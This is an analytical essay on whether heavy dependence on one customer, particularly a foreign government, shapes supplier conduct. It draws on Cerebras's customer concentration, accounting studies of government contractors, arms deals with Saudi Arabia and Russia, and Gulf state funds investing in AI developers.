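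The contract gives OpenAI several kinds of leverage. OpenAI can cancel some or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses delivery dates or falls far enough short on service. If the agreement ends for any reason except an uncorrected serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. That risk was small in March, when Cerebras had more in restricted cash than it owed, but it grows as the company spends the money on equipment and data centres. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras also signed leases worth about $3.9 billion over their full terms for data centres it had not yet begun to use, and it has limited ability to end such leases early.

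Cerebras is in a similar position to the owner of the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example, who has already committed the costs and faces a buyer who can ask for better terms. Its position is better if other customers are waiting for the space. OpenAI also has reasons to keep Cerebras financially healthy, including a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million non-voting shares at almost no cost. Most of the warrant takes effect only as the deal progresses. At the price in the May share sale, all the shares would be worth about $6.2 billion.

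OpenAI, a private American company, also has a contract that bars Cerebras from supplying certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. Some other Cerebras customers have similar clauses. Cerebras doesn't name all of these customers, so G42 may be one of them. Large private buyers ask for such clauses for ordinary commercial reasons, so finding one in a contract with Abu Dhabi would not by itself prove foreign political influence.

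Results from later in 2026 are consistent with a shift from Abu Dhabi to OpenAI. 24/7 Wall St. reported that third-quarter revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cerebras had predicted that OpenAI would increase the cloud share of revenue. G42, by contrast, had accounted for 97% of hardware revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. But the split between hardware and services is an imperfect guide to who the customers are. In the first quarter of 2026, G42 and MBZUAI together spent at least $30 million more than Cerebras's entire hardware revenue, so they must have been buying services too.

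Cerebras has been signing up other customers. Amazon's cloud division agreed in June to lease its systems, in exchange for guaranteed manufacturing capacity and an exclusivity clause of its own. Cerebras announced contracts with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable in its second-quarter results, and a deal with Microsoft followed in November (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). These contracts should make it easier for Cerebras to refuse any one buyer, but for now shareholders are watching OpenAI. Prior's *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (2026) reports that in early December this relationship was moving the share price more than any technology partnership announced that month.

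### Exposure and conduct

The figures show how much Cerebras stood to lose, but not whether Abu Dhabi asked it to do anything or whether it changed its conduct without being asked. In the *Risk Factors* passage on large customers, Cerebras warns that G42 or MBZUAI might buy less, fail to perform their contracts or choose a competitor, and that changes in UAE law could hurt sales. All of these would cost shareholders money, whereas a concession that kept a customer happy would protect revenue and so would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

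Cerebras has little say over what most of the models on its machines will answer. The main exception is its modelling service, in which its engineers help customers build models. They worked with G42 and MBZUAI on Jais, an Arabic and English language model. Any influence on what a model refuses to say would be easier to look for in that work than in Cerebras's accounts. It would still be hard to distinguish pressure on a supplier from a customer's ordinary right to specify the product it is paying for.

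If Abu Dhabi's share of Cerebras's revenue keeps falling, outsiders could run a rough before-and-after test by looking for changes in the prices, delivery priority and contract terms that Abu Dhabi gets. They would have to allow for the state of the chip market, which affects all three, and for the possibility that OpenAI's demands had replaced G42's.

Even basic facts about a private company's customers reach the public late. MBZUAI overtook G42 as Cerebras's biggest customer during 2025, between the company's two attempts to list. In late December 2025, Semafor still described G42 as the biggest, although MBZUAI had bought more than twice as much that year. Cerebras published the correct figures in April 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public.

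## Statistical studies of firms that sell mainly to governments

Cerebras's filings can't show how the company would have behaved with different customers. Accounting and finance researchers study such questions by comparing hundreds or thousands of firms, some of which sell to governments. Most of them study American firms that sell to the US government, which publishes its contracts. Their results suggest that a government buyer can change a supplier's conduct, but it is less clear how much of the change comes from the supplier's dependence on that buyer.

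### Government audits and what firms tell investors

American procurement rules require agencies to check a supplier's finances, accounting systems and internal controls before awarding a contract, and often afterwards. In *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, Samuels (2018) asked whether these checks improve what suppliers tell investors. The sample covers 79,383 firm-years (one firm in one year) between 2000 and 2016, and firms had federal contracts in 23,182 of them. Firms with the largest contracts relative to their sales were about 11% more likely than firms without contracts to publish a forecast of their own results. They also issued about two more forecasts a year (the sample average was 4.8) and announced annual earnings two and a half days sooner.

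Well-run firms may win more contracts, so Samuels followed firms that won their first federal contract and matched each with a similar firm that had none. The new contractors then issued more forecasts, covering more items, than the matched firms. But winning a contract had no clear effect on whether a firm published forecasts at all.

A further test used a 1970 law that imposed uniform cost accounting rules on defence contractors, which had opposed them. Samuels compared 72 of the largest contractors with 2,832 other firms in the same industries. After the law, the contractors' share prices stayed unchanged on about five fewer days a year, relative to those of the other firms. Fewer such days suggest that investors are better informed, although share prices can move more often for many other reasons.

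The link between contract size and disclosure was stronger where contracts brought closer scrutiny, such as when the government reimburses a supplier's costs and so has to check them. In the published version, Samuels (2020) attributes the improved disclosure to procurement's demands on a firm's internal information, since better records make it easier to publish a forecast.

Dependence probably explains little of this. The median contractor's federal contracts were worth 0.1% of its annual sales, and a first-time contractor needed contracts worth only 0.5% of sales to enter the matched sample. Contracts exceeded 77% of sales in about 1% of contractor-years (roughly 230 observations), so Cerebras would be an extreme case even among government contractors.

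*Corporate Communications with Government Executive Officials* (Heitz, Wang and Yu, 2025) compared firms that were more dependent on government sales with other firms, before and after the STOCK Act, a 2012 law that barred officials from profiting from non-public information. The more dependent firms had earned at least 10% of their revenue from the government in three of the previous four years. After the law, they cut the number of forecasts they issued for items other than earnings per share by 8.62%, or 0.31 forecasts a year, relative to the other firms. The fall was largest among the firms that relied most on government sales. The dependent firms also gave more ranges and fewer exact figures.

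Heitz and colleagues argue that officials became more careful about talking to suppliers in private, so managers knew less about future contracts. They didn't observe those conversations. The automatic federal spending cuts of 2013 also made contractors' revenue harder to predict, and would have affected the same firms.

These findings are compatible with Samuels's. Audits may lead contractors to publish more than other firms, while the most dependent contractors also rely on private hints from officials. Neither result is evidence that suppliers keep quiet for fear of losing a contract. Both concern financial forecasts, which are a poor guide to other kinds of disclosure. An AI developer could predict next year's revenue to within 2% because a foreign ministry shares its plans, yet not disclose a break-in at that ministry.

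### Secrecy and unnamed customers

Government work can also limit what a supplier may publish. Washington Technology's *Rise of classified revenues creates transparency challenge* (2017) reported that nearly every listed government contractor warns investors that it can't tell them everything because some of its work is classified. A contractor may have excellent accounts but be unable to explain where part of its revenue comes from. Its accounts would score well on Samuels's measures, which wouldn't show what had been left out.

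Firms hide information about private customers too. Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012), in *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers*, examined American firms' disclosures about their customers from 1976 to 2006 and found strong evidence that managers withhold customer information partly to keep it from competitors. *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* notes that firms in that sample left 28% of their major customers unnamed, and that withholding a name doesn't necessarily break the disclosure rules.

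The main weakness of this evidence is that firms that fear competitors may also differ from other firms in many other ways. *Trade secrets law and corporate disclosure* addresses this by using changes in state law. American state courts adopted, at different times, a doctrine that can stop employees from joining a rival if they would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. When rivals can learn less by hiring a firm's staff, the firm's public disclosures become more valuable to them. Firms in the affected states responded by revealing less about who their customers were, especially in industries that new competitors could easily enter.

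An unnamed customer, such as the one in Cerebras's accounts, is therefore weak evidence of political pressure.

Suppliers may also prefer a government that keeps their secrets. Contractors must give American agencies sensitive business information, which outsiders can sometimes obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that firms became more willing to bid for federal contracts after the Supreme Court strengthened the protection of such information in 2019. A foreign state with strict secrecy laws might attract AI developers for the same reason, even if they have nothing embarrassing to hide.

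### Pollution and taxes

Of these studies, *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing safety conduct. It covers toxic emissions by 793 listed American firms from 2001 to 2019. A 1% increase in a firm's number of federal contracts was associated with a fall of about 0.09% in its emissions. The association was stronger for firms that relied more on government contracts.

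To isolate the effect of government purchases, Chen and colleagues used changes in the chairs of congressional committees. When a politician takes over a powerful committee, federal purchases from firms in that politician's state often rise, for reasons unrelated to the firms' emissions. Firms in the new chairs' states cut their toxic emissions by 29.7% relative to other firms. They also became 10.6 percentage points more likely to train employees in environmental management and 11.7 points more likely to invest in reducing pollution.

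The two estimates of the fall in pollution are hard to reconcile. At the rate in the first estimate, a firm's contracts would have to grow more than thirtyfold to cut its emissions by 29.7%. Either the first estimate is much too low, or a new chair affects local firms in other ways, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. The data also come from plants' own reports, so contractors with more to lose from a scandal might understate their emissions more.

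Still, greater dependence on the US government went with less harmful conduct, which the government had asked for. Its procurement rules favour less toxic products and require contracting officers to monitor suppliers' environmental practices, and it can sue or drop a supplier that breaks the rules. An AI developer might respond similarly to a foreign government that wrote security testing into its contracts and checked the results, but the study gives no reason to expect this response if the government makes no such demands.

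The taxes that government contractors pay provide some evidence on their bargaining power. Mills, Nutter and Schwab (2013), in *The Effect of Political Sensitivity and Bargaining Power on Taxes*, scored federal contractors on how visible their contracts made them and how much the contracts mattered to the firm. Contractors with higher scores paid more federal tax, all else equal, but the increase was smaller for those with more bargaining power. The study measured bargaining power by the share of a firm's contract revenue won without competition, the share from defence contracts, and how concentrated the firm's industry was.

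This fits bargaining theory, which predicts that a supplier will concede less if the government can't easily replace it. But a firm may also win contracts without competition because it has friends in the agency, in which case lower taxes could reflect favouritism.

Contractors may also pay more tax because the authorities watch them more closely. Gillette, Polk and Stinson tested this in *Targets of Convenience?*, using data from 2013 onwards and samples of 3,612 and 3,222 contractor-years. They measured the size of a firm's government contracts and the share of its revenue from them separately, and found that both were associated with more scrutiny from the tax authority. One of their measures of scrutiny counts how much a firm discusses the tax authority in its annual report, so a contractor that discloses more could appear to face more scrutiny. For other regulators, the associations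 were mostly negative, so a general rule about how regulators treat dependent firms is doubtful.

### Whether government customers are safer

Dhaliwal, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *Customer concentration risk and the cost of equity capital*, found that investors normally demand a higher return, known as the cost of equity, from firms that depend on a few large customers. The increase was larger for suppliers that were more likely to lose a major customer or would lose more if one left. For suppliers whose large customers were governments, concentration was associated with a lower cost of equity. The main result held when the researchers matched similar firms and used instrumental variables to separate cause from correlation.

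According to *Customer concentration types and public debt contracts*, firms with the US government as a major customer paid less to borrow from bond investors, although the paper adds a reservation about firms whose sales depend too heavily on the government. It used changes in senators' seniority on powerful committees and the 2009 stimulus package, both of which can shift government spending for reasons outside a firm's control.

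Goldman (2020), in *Government as Customer of Last Resort*, compared US federal contractors with similar firms during the 2008–09 financial crisis. By 2009, the contractors had 15% higher market value, 18% higher capital spending and 26% more bank credit. An average amount of government purchases also reduced job losses at local retailers by 35%. The US government could keep buying while private customers cut back, but a foreign state that depends on oil income might have to cut its purchases when an AI company most needed them.

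*Uncle Sam Rising* (Josephson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that dependence on government revenue raised a firm's value but also its risk. One way to reconcile this with the other results is to distinguish risks that affect the whole economy from risks that affect one firm. Government contracts can protect a supplier in a recession while leaving it exposed to a budget vote or a change of minister. For an AI company that might have to refuse its largest customer, the firm-specific risk is more important, because the customer controls part of it.

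A stable customer may also weaken a supplier's ability to find others. Samuels cites Cohen and Malloy (2016), who found that firms with more than 10% of their sales to the government invested less in physical and intellectual capital and grew more slowly than their industry peers. Belenzon and Cioaca (2022) give a more favourable account in *Buyers of First Resort*. From data on $5.9 trillion of contracts and 4,520 listed firms between 1980 and 2015, they conclude that firms invest in scientific research to improve their chances of winning guaranteed government demand. Research done to win one government's orders may not help a firm sell to other customers.

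### Governments that choose agreeable suppliers

A government can also get the conduct it wants by choosing suppliers that already behave that way. Chen and colleagues found that firms with environmental violations in the previous five years won fewer and smaller federal contracts, so some of the link between government customers and cleaner firms comes from selection.

In *Ideological Customer Capital*, Dou, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined whether agencies choose contractors on political grounds. They combined federal contracts with data on firms' political leanings, carbon emissions, female leadership and ties to China, then estimated a model of how agencies pick winners. In information technology, firms with carbon emissions one standard deviation lower earned about 10% more from procurement than the median firm, and firms with female leadership one standard deviation lower earned 9.6%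 more. Political alignment with the purchasing agency mattered little in that industry, but it helped firms in office management and hurt them in transport and logistics, so the results don't show one consistent preference.

The model treats each firm's characteristics as fixed, on the grounds that they change slowly and are costly to alter. The estimates therefore can't show how much firms change to please the buyer.

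Researchers studying AI companies could easily mistake selection for pressure. A foreign interior ministry that wants a model without a filter against identifying people may sign with a developer that never had one. If researchers later found that developers dependent on foreign states had weaker safety policies, they could wrongly conclude that the customers had caused the difference. To distinguish selection from pressure, they would need each developer's policy from before negotiations began as well as afterwards.

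### Applying the results to AI developers

None of these researchers measured model safety or studied sales to a foreign government. *Government as Ally* (2025) looks beyond the United States and examines how procurement influences financial reporting at listed Chinese firms, but it concerns those firms' dealings with their own government.

The difference between home and foreign buyers affects nearly every result above. The US government can tax, regulate and prosecute its suppliers. In 2016, for example, Lockheed Martin paid $5 million to settle allegations that it had broken hazardous waste laws and submitted false claims to the Department of Energy. A supplier that behaves well may be responding to those powers more than to the prospect of further orders. A state has fewer legal powers over a company based elsewhere, so its influence should depend more on its orders and on any staff and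 equipment the company has in its territory.

Most of the samples also consist of listed companies, which publish audited accounts and often forecasts. Many AI developers are private, so researchers can't use share prices to infer how well informed their investors are. Samuels used 72 large contractors to test one change in the law, but researchers would struggle to find as many developers of large models with known customers and comparable safety records. With so few firms, one unusual company could produce or hide an effect.

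Researchers could use recent American policy to study how suppliers respond when a government's demands change. An executive order of January 2025 required federal contractors to certify that they didn't run unlawful diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. According to *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*, the order didn't define the prohibited conduct, and a second order in March 2026 extended federal oversight to subcontractors several tiers removed from the government. Researchers could compare contractors with similar firms that have no federal work. If the contractors also dropped clearly lawful programmes while the other firms kept theirs, that would be some evidence of anticipatory compliance.

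*Science under Threat?* (2026) uses a similar design to study academics. It compares economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal funding with less exposed economists, and measures how much more the first group changes the content of its research after 2024 in response to perceived political pressure. Because economics receives relatively little federal money, the comparison helps to separate the effect of fearing to offend a funder from the direct effect of losing its money.

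A comparable study of AI would record how much each developer earned from a foreign state before a political dispute, then check whether the developers that earned the most changed their safety policies more than the others while the state was still paying them. If they changed their policies only after the state stopped paying, a shortage of money would be a more likely explanation than deference to the state.

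## Arms contracts with Saudi Arabia and Russia

Most of the contractors in those studies sold to their own government. Arms makers also sell to foreign ones, under contracts that can run for decades and need their home government's permission. Britain and Canada each had strong reasons to interfere with a Saudi contract but protected it, while France and Germany stopped deliveries that their companies had already agreed to make. A government made the main decision in all four cases, so they are better evidence about home governments than about suppliers.

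### Britain drops a fraud inquiry

Al-Yamamah was a series of arms deals between the British and Saudi governments that began in 1985. As Britain's prime contractor, the British arms maker BAE Systems and its predecessor supplied Tornado and Hawk jets to Saudi Arabia. The Independent put the deals' value at £43 billion. In July 2004, Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating allegations that BAE had paid bribes in connection with the deals.

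BAE could have survived without Saudi Arabia. BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2006* (2006) attributes £1,993 million of the company's £13,765 million in sales to the whole Middle East, so the Saudi share was at most about 14%. The United States and Canada provided 39%. Saudi Arabia may have mattered more to profits than to sales, because the division that ran the Saudi business earned about 35% of the combined profit of BAE's five main divisions. But that division also served the British armed forces and Australia, and the report doesn't split its profit by country. BAE also hoped to sell the Saudis 72 Typhoon fighters, so losing the customer would at least have forced it to change its plans.

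The fullest account of what happened to the inquiry is the High Court of Justice's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), a ruling on a challenge by two campaign groups. In October 2005, the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents on the Saudi contracts. In response, BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General, the minister who supervises the SFO, to stop the investigation. They argued that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and that Britain would almost inevitably lose its largest export contract in a decade. They also feared that the Saudi government would regard obeying the order as a serious breach of confidentiality.

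In its letter, BAE asked its own authorities to drop a legal demand for information, partly because its customer, Saudi Arabia, would object. The court's account includes no Saudi request for the letter, so it may be an example of anticipatory compliance. But BAE was under investigation and would have wanted the inquiry to end whatever Saudi Arabia thought.

Senior officials repeated BAE's commercial argument and added that Saudi Arabia was important for counter-terrorism and stability in the Middle East. An international bribery convention that Britain had joined forbids prosecutors from considering the national economic interest or relations with another state. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) official in charge of the case advised that any major inquiry into defence contracts was likely to have economic and political consequences, and that these consequences therefore had to be irrelevant.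 In January 2006, the Attorney General and the SFO's director decided to continue the investigation.

That summer the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. According to the campaign groups, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi national security adviser, then told the prime minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end intelligence and diplomatic cooperation unless the inquiry stopped. The government didn't dispute this, and the court proceeded on that basis but noted that Bandar had not had a chance to give his side. The Attorney General still refused to end the case. The SFO's assistant director, Helen Garlick, pointed out that officials had predicted the same harm a year earlier and it hadn't happened.

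The SFO's director then met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times. The ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets were at risk". On 8 December, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to the Attorney General, urging him to reconsider. Blair wrote mainly about national security but also mentioned the difficulty the case was causing for the Typhoon negotiations. Prince Bandar had recently spent a week in Paris discussing French fighters as an alternative. On 14 December 2006, the director ended the inquiry and announced that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

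Nine months later, the two governments signed an agreement for the 72 Typhoons, BAE Systems told investors in *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the UK Government* (2007). The Saudi defence ministry put the price at £4.43 billion, according to Abdul Ghafour's *Kingdom Buys 72 Typhoon Jets* (2007).

Security probably influenced the director more than exports did. The Typhoon order had been at risk since 2005, and he and the Attorney General had refused to drop the case to save it. The new factor in 2006 was an explicit threat to withdraw help against terrorism. But the threat also covered the aircraft order, and the ministers who advised the director cared about both, so nobody can cleanly separate the two motives. A state that shares valuable intelligence could put similar pressure on an AI company's home government even if it bought very little from the company.

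The High Court ruled in April 2008 that the director had acted unlawfully. It held that an official may submit to a threat only after showing a court that there was no alternative. In July, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously disagreed. According to New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), the judges asked only whether the decision fell within the director's legal discretion, and Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* reported that Baroness Hale agreed with the result but found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way to threats.

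BAE's shareholders learned little about any of this at the time. The chairman's letter in the 2006 annual report says that the SFO had ended its Saudi investigation and that BAE's ethics policies were "clear and unambiguous". It doesn't mention the company's attempt to have the investigation stopped, or the Saudi threat.

### The same supplier with a smaller customer

The SFO continued to investigate BAE's dealings in other countries, including Tanzania, which had agreed in 1999 to buy a radar system for $39.97 million. BAE paid about $12.4 million to companies controlled by a local agent and recorded it as payment for technical services. In 2010, BAE pleaded guilty to failing to keep adequate accounting records. In *R v BAE Systems PLC*, the judge, Bean (2010), found no evidence that BAE was party to an agreement to corrupt, but concluded that it had concealed payments meant to let the agent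 pay whomever he chose to secure the contract.

Tanzania was a tiny customer, so dependence can't explain why BAE hid those payments, and it may not explain much of BAE's conduct in Saudi Arabia either. But the British authorities took the Tanzanian case to court and dropped the Saudi one. The comparison is imperfect because Tanzania had no similar intelligence to withhold and the evidence may have differed. The Attorney General doubted that the SFO could prove bribery in the Saudi case, and BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved its payments.

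A British court fined BAE £500,000 and ordered it to pay £225,000 in costs. BAE also agreed to pay £30 million, less any financial orders the court imposed, for the benefit of the people of Tanzania. In return, the SFO closed all its investigations into BAE and promised not to prosecute it for anything it had done before February 2010. Bean was surprised that a prosecutor would grant a "blanket indemnity" even for offences the company hadn't disclosed.

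In March 2010, BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to make false statements about its anti-bribery programme and to break arms export rules. It was fined $400 million, roughly nine times the British settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million Criminal*, BAE had provided substantial benefits to a Saudi official with influence over fighter purchases. It had also agreed to transfer more than £10 million and a further $9 million to an intermediary's Swiss account, aware that some of the money would very probably reach the same official.

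Garlick had warned in 2006 that the United States might take up the case if Britain dropped it. A second government can therefore limit the effect of pressure on the first, provided the company does enough business in the second country to fall under its laws. The United States had its own grievance, since BAE had misled American agencies, and it acted even though it also sold weapons to Saudi Arabia and worked closely with the Saudis on security.

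BAE later fought Saudi Arabia over price. RUSI's *BAE Systems' Salam Deal Hints at the Importance of Defence Industrial Partnerships* reports that the company considered the 2007 price for the Typhoons too low and that the project nearly collapsed before the two sides agreed on pricing in February 2014. A supplier can evidently resist a very large customer for years when its profit is at stake. It is less clear whether BAE would have fought as hard over a safety rule or a use of the aircraft it disliked.

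### Canada keeps its armoured vehicle contract

In February 2014, the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company that signs export contracts for Canadian manufacturers, agreed to sell Saudi Arabia light armoured vehicles for C$14 billion (about US$10 billion). A subsidiary of the American arms maker General Dynamics builds the vehicles in London, Ontario. Spread evenly over the planned 14 years, the contract would provide less than 2% of the parent company's revenue. It was far more important to the Ontario factory, but General Dynamics doesn't publish the factory's sales by customer.

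The government that took office in 2015 inherited the contract. In April 2016, the foreign minister explained why it would go ahead in *Statement by the Hon. Stéphane Dion, Canada's Minister of Foreign of Affairs* (Dion, 2016). He said that if Canada cancelled, taxpayers would have to cover the penalties and almost 2,000 workers would lose their jobs. He added that Saudi Arabia was a partner against the Islamic State group and that another country would probably supply the vehicles anyway. Dion also argued that the best available information showed no misuse of earlier Canadian vehicles, and promised to suspend or revoke the export permits if that changed.

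Dion said the decision to honour the contract came before the decision on permits, which was his responsibility. A permit review is meant to decide whether a sale should happen, but he was reviewing one that his government had already promised to complete, and refusing the permits could have exposed a state-owned company to damages.

Keeping the contract didn't protect Canada's other ties with Saudi Arabia. In August 2018, after Canada's foreign ministry criticised the arrest of activists, Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador and ordered its state-funded students to leave Canada. Dion had named these students, who numbered more than 16,000, among the ties that cancelling the contract would harm. Saudi Arabia kept the vehicle contract in place, perhaps because it wanted the vehicles.

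Two months later, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Canada stopped issuing new permits for arms exports to Saudi Arabia, but the freeze didn't cover existing contracts, including the one for armoured vehicles, according to Radio Canada International's *Canada cuts new deal with Saudi Arabia* (2020). In December 2018, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said he was looking for a way out of the deal, as Middle East Eye's *Canada lifts Khashoggi-inspired freeze on arms exports to Saudi Arabia* reports. He had earlier suggested that leaving could cost about C$1 billion.

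The government's real exposure was much larger. In April 2020, the foreign and finance ministers revealed that cancelling the contract could have cost the government billions of dollars, possibly the full C$14 billion (Champagne and Morneau, 2020, *Canada improves terms of light armored vehicles contract*). Even disclosing any of the contract's terms could have had the same result. Saudi law governed the contract, and any dispute would go to Saudi courts.

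The maximum damages would have been about C$7 million for each of the 2,000 jobs that Dion wanted to protect. The penalty was therefore probably a stronger reason to continue than employment, although the maximum may never have been likely. Canadians couldn't judge this for themselves, because the contract didn't allow their government to show them why cancellation would be as expensive as it said.

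By 2020, the ministers had negotiated better terms. They could discuss parts of the contract in public, and Canada would no longer face financial risk if it delayed or refused a permit because Saudi Arabia had broken its promises about how it would use the vehicles. But Khashoggi's killers didn't use armoured vehicles, so a government that wanted to cancel the contract over his killing might still have had to pay.

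Saudi Arabia and General Dynamics also benefited. Canada ended its freeze and began reviewing about four dozen waiting permit applications. SD Québec's *General Dynamics saw $1 billion bump after Canada-Saudi accord* (2020) reports that Saudi Arabia owed General Dynamics $1.5 billion by October 2019 and paid $1 billion soon after the renegotiation. The article says the vehicles had been on hold since 2018, but Middle East Eye reports that some exports continued under existing permits.

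Unpaid bills can strengthen a customer's position, because a supplier that ends the relationship may never collect them. General Dynamics could easily absorb a loss of $1.5 billion, or about 4% of a year's revenue. A young AI company owed a similar share of a much larger Saudi contract might not be able to make payroll. There is no public evidence that Saudi Arabia withheld the money to pressure Canada, and late payment has many other causes.

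### France and Germany stop deliveries

In 2011, the French naval shipbuilder DCNS agreed to build two Mistral-class helicopter carriers for Russia for about €1.2 billion. Spread over four years, the contract was worth roughly a tenth of the company's annual sales. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States and several eastern European countries urged France not to deliver the ships. President François Hollande at first planned to deliver at least one, and the European Union's arms embargo that summer exempted existing contracts. But in November, with the first ship nearly ready, he suspended delivery.

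The two governments ended the deal in August 2015. France repaid Russia about €950 million, which covered advances of roughly €893 million and some of Russia's spending on training and equipment. Egypt then bought both ships for about the same amount. The French side took in about €300 million less than the original price and had to look after the ships and adapt them for their new owner. The French state owned most of DCNS, so much of any loss would have fallen on taxpayers.

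France had better alternatives to its contract than Canada did. It could resell the ships, and by 2014 the Saint-Nazaire shipyard that built them had won large orders for cruise liners. France's allies also wanted it to cancel, whereas Britain and Canada regarded Saudi Arabia as a security partner. Russia settled for a refund instead of spending years seeking damages in court.

Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the Khashoggi killing, and in November 2018 it extended the halt to deliveries it had already approved. Germany had licensed about €416 million of arms exports to Saudi Arabia in the first nine months of that year, under a tenth of its total for 2018, so the country depended little on this customer. Individual firms were more exposed. The shipbuilder Lürssen was building patrol boats for the kingdom in the small Baltic town of Wolgast and had to put workers there on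 short time. Airbus recorded a charge of €221 million in 2019 because of the suspended licences.

The halt also affected companies outside Germany. BAE needed German parts for the Typhoon, and Saudi Arabia had signed a preliminary agreement in March 2018 to buy 48 more. Saudi Arabia had provided 16% of BAE's sales in 2017, according to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2017* (2017). In early 2019, the British foreign secretary asked Germany to exempt joint European projects. That March, Germany extended its halt but allowed companies to keep supplying parts for joint projects, on conditions meant to keep the finished weapons from reaching Saudi Arabia for the time being. Germany opposed the sale of the 48 Typhoons until January 2024.

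BAE's dependence on Saudi Arabia gave Britain a reason to put pressure on Germany, which had much less at stake. The same could happen with an AI developer whose cloud provider or chip supplier is based in another country. If that country's government blocked a sale, the developer could lose its largest customer, and the developer's own government might then lobby for the sale to go ahead.

### How an export contract binds the home government

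A ban by the home government can bind a supplier in the way Schelling described, but only if the government is willing to lose the sale. A large export contract can make the government less willing by giving it some of the supplier's reasons to please the buyer. The Canadian government was a party to the contract through its own corporation, and the British government had made the underlying agreement with the Saudis. Each then had to supervise a company while trying to keep that company's customer.

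The terms of a contract can ease or worsen this conflict. If Canada had cancelled its Saudi contract, it might have owed damages equal to the whole price, while cancelling the Mistrals cost France about a quarter of the price. For an AI deal, it would be useful to know whether the developer's government has guaranteed delivery, whose courts would hear a dispute and who pays if the government refuses an export licence. A government that has guaranteed delivery of a model may be reluctant to support a developer that wants to withdraw access over misuse.

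Formal independence helps officials resist political pressure, but it has limits. The SFO's director was legally free to ignore ministers, and he and the Attorney General resisted commercial arguments for over a year. The director gave way when diplomats and ministers told him that people might die, a claim he had no means of checking.

These cases can't show how often home governments give way. Journalists and campaigners remember them because they involved a murder, a war and a royal threat, and the Saudi pressure on Britain became public largely because two campaign groups went to court. Governments approve and refuse many other arms exports without publicity. A fairer test would examine all of a country's licence applications over several years to see whether officials were slower to refuse a sale when the buyer was more important to the supplier. It would also have to account for sales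 that companies never propose because they expect a refusal.

These cases are even weaker evidence about what companies refuse to do. Arms makers seldom claim a right to judge how a customer uses their products, and usually leave that decision to the government that licenses the export. BAE Systems' *Preliminary Announcement 2006* (2006) lists 4,600 employees in Saudi Arabia, and the company kept supporting the Saudi air force under British licences during the war in Yemen. BAE could have backed an objection by withholding the constant maintenance that modern aircraft need, but it had never promised to police their use. AI developers often make that promise in their use policies, so a large customer can ask them to give up a power that arms makers rarely claim.

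## State investment funds as shareholders of AI companies

Funds owned by Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia hold shares in the largest American model developers, although there is no public evidence that any of these states is a dominant customer of one. A company loses revenue as soon as a customer stops buying, but when a shareholder sells its shares to another investor, the company keeps the money it originally received for them. A shareholder's leverage therefore comes from the rights attached to its shares and from money it has not yet invested.

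### What a passive stake removes

Suppose a state fund pays a developer $300 million for 10% of its shares, with ordinary votes, a board seat and regular confidential reports. The fund can vote on mergers, and its director can argue against a safety rule before the public has heard of it. From the reports, the fund can also learn how much cash the developer has left, and therefore when the developer's bargaining position will be weakest. Accepting a passive, non-voting stake instead would reduce the fund's influence but not eliminate it.

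| Source of influence | Ordinary shares with a board seat | Passive, non-voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on directors and mergers | Yes | No, except where the law requires a vote |
| A voice in board meetings | Yes | No |
| Confidential information | Usually | Only if a contract grants it |
| Offering or withholding future money | Yes | Yes |
| Selling the shares in public | Yes | Yes |
| Orders from the fund's government | Yes | Yes |

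A state fund that publicly sells its shares can frighten other investors and make employees' shares worth less, but the sale also costs the fund money. The fund usually has more influence through future funding. If a developer has $400 million in cash and spends $40 million a month more than it earns, it must raise money within ten months. Managers who expect the fund to provide half of the next round have a reason to keep it happy, even if it can't vote. They have much less reason if other investors are ready to provide the money.

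CFIUS can review a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. A stake that carries none of these formal rights is generally outside its authority, even if the investor is widely expected to pay for the company's computers next year.

Developers can also influence investors by controlling their access to information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has testified that investors with access to the company's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

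### Anthropic's change of policy on Gulf money

In March 2024, the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling an 8% stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and its executives cited national security, according to anonymous sources in a CNBC report quoted by The Block. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights, so the company must have seen some other risk in Saudi ownership or feared for its reputation. It did accept Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala, and a company owned by the fund bought the largest block for about $500 million. That money went to FTX's creditors, so the sale did not make Anthropic financially reliant on Mubadala.

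In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message leaked to Wired that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him as putting the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. In a 2024 essay, he had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

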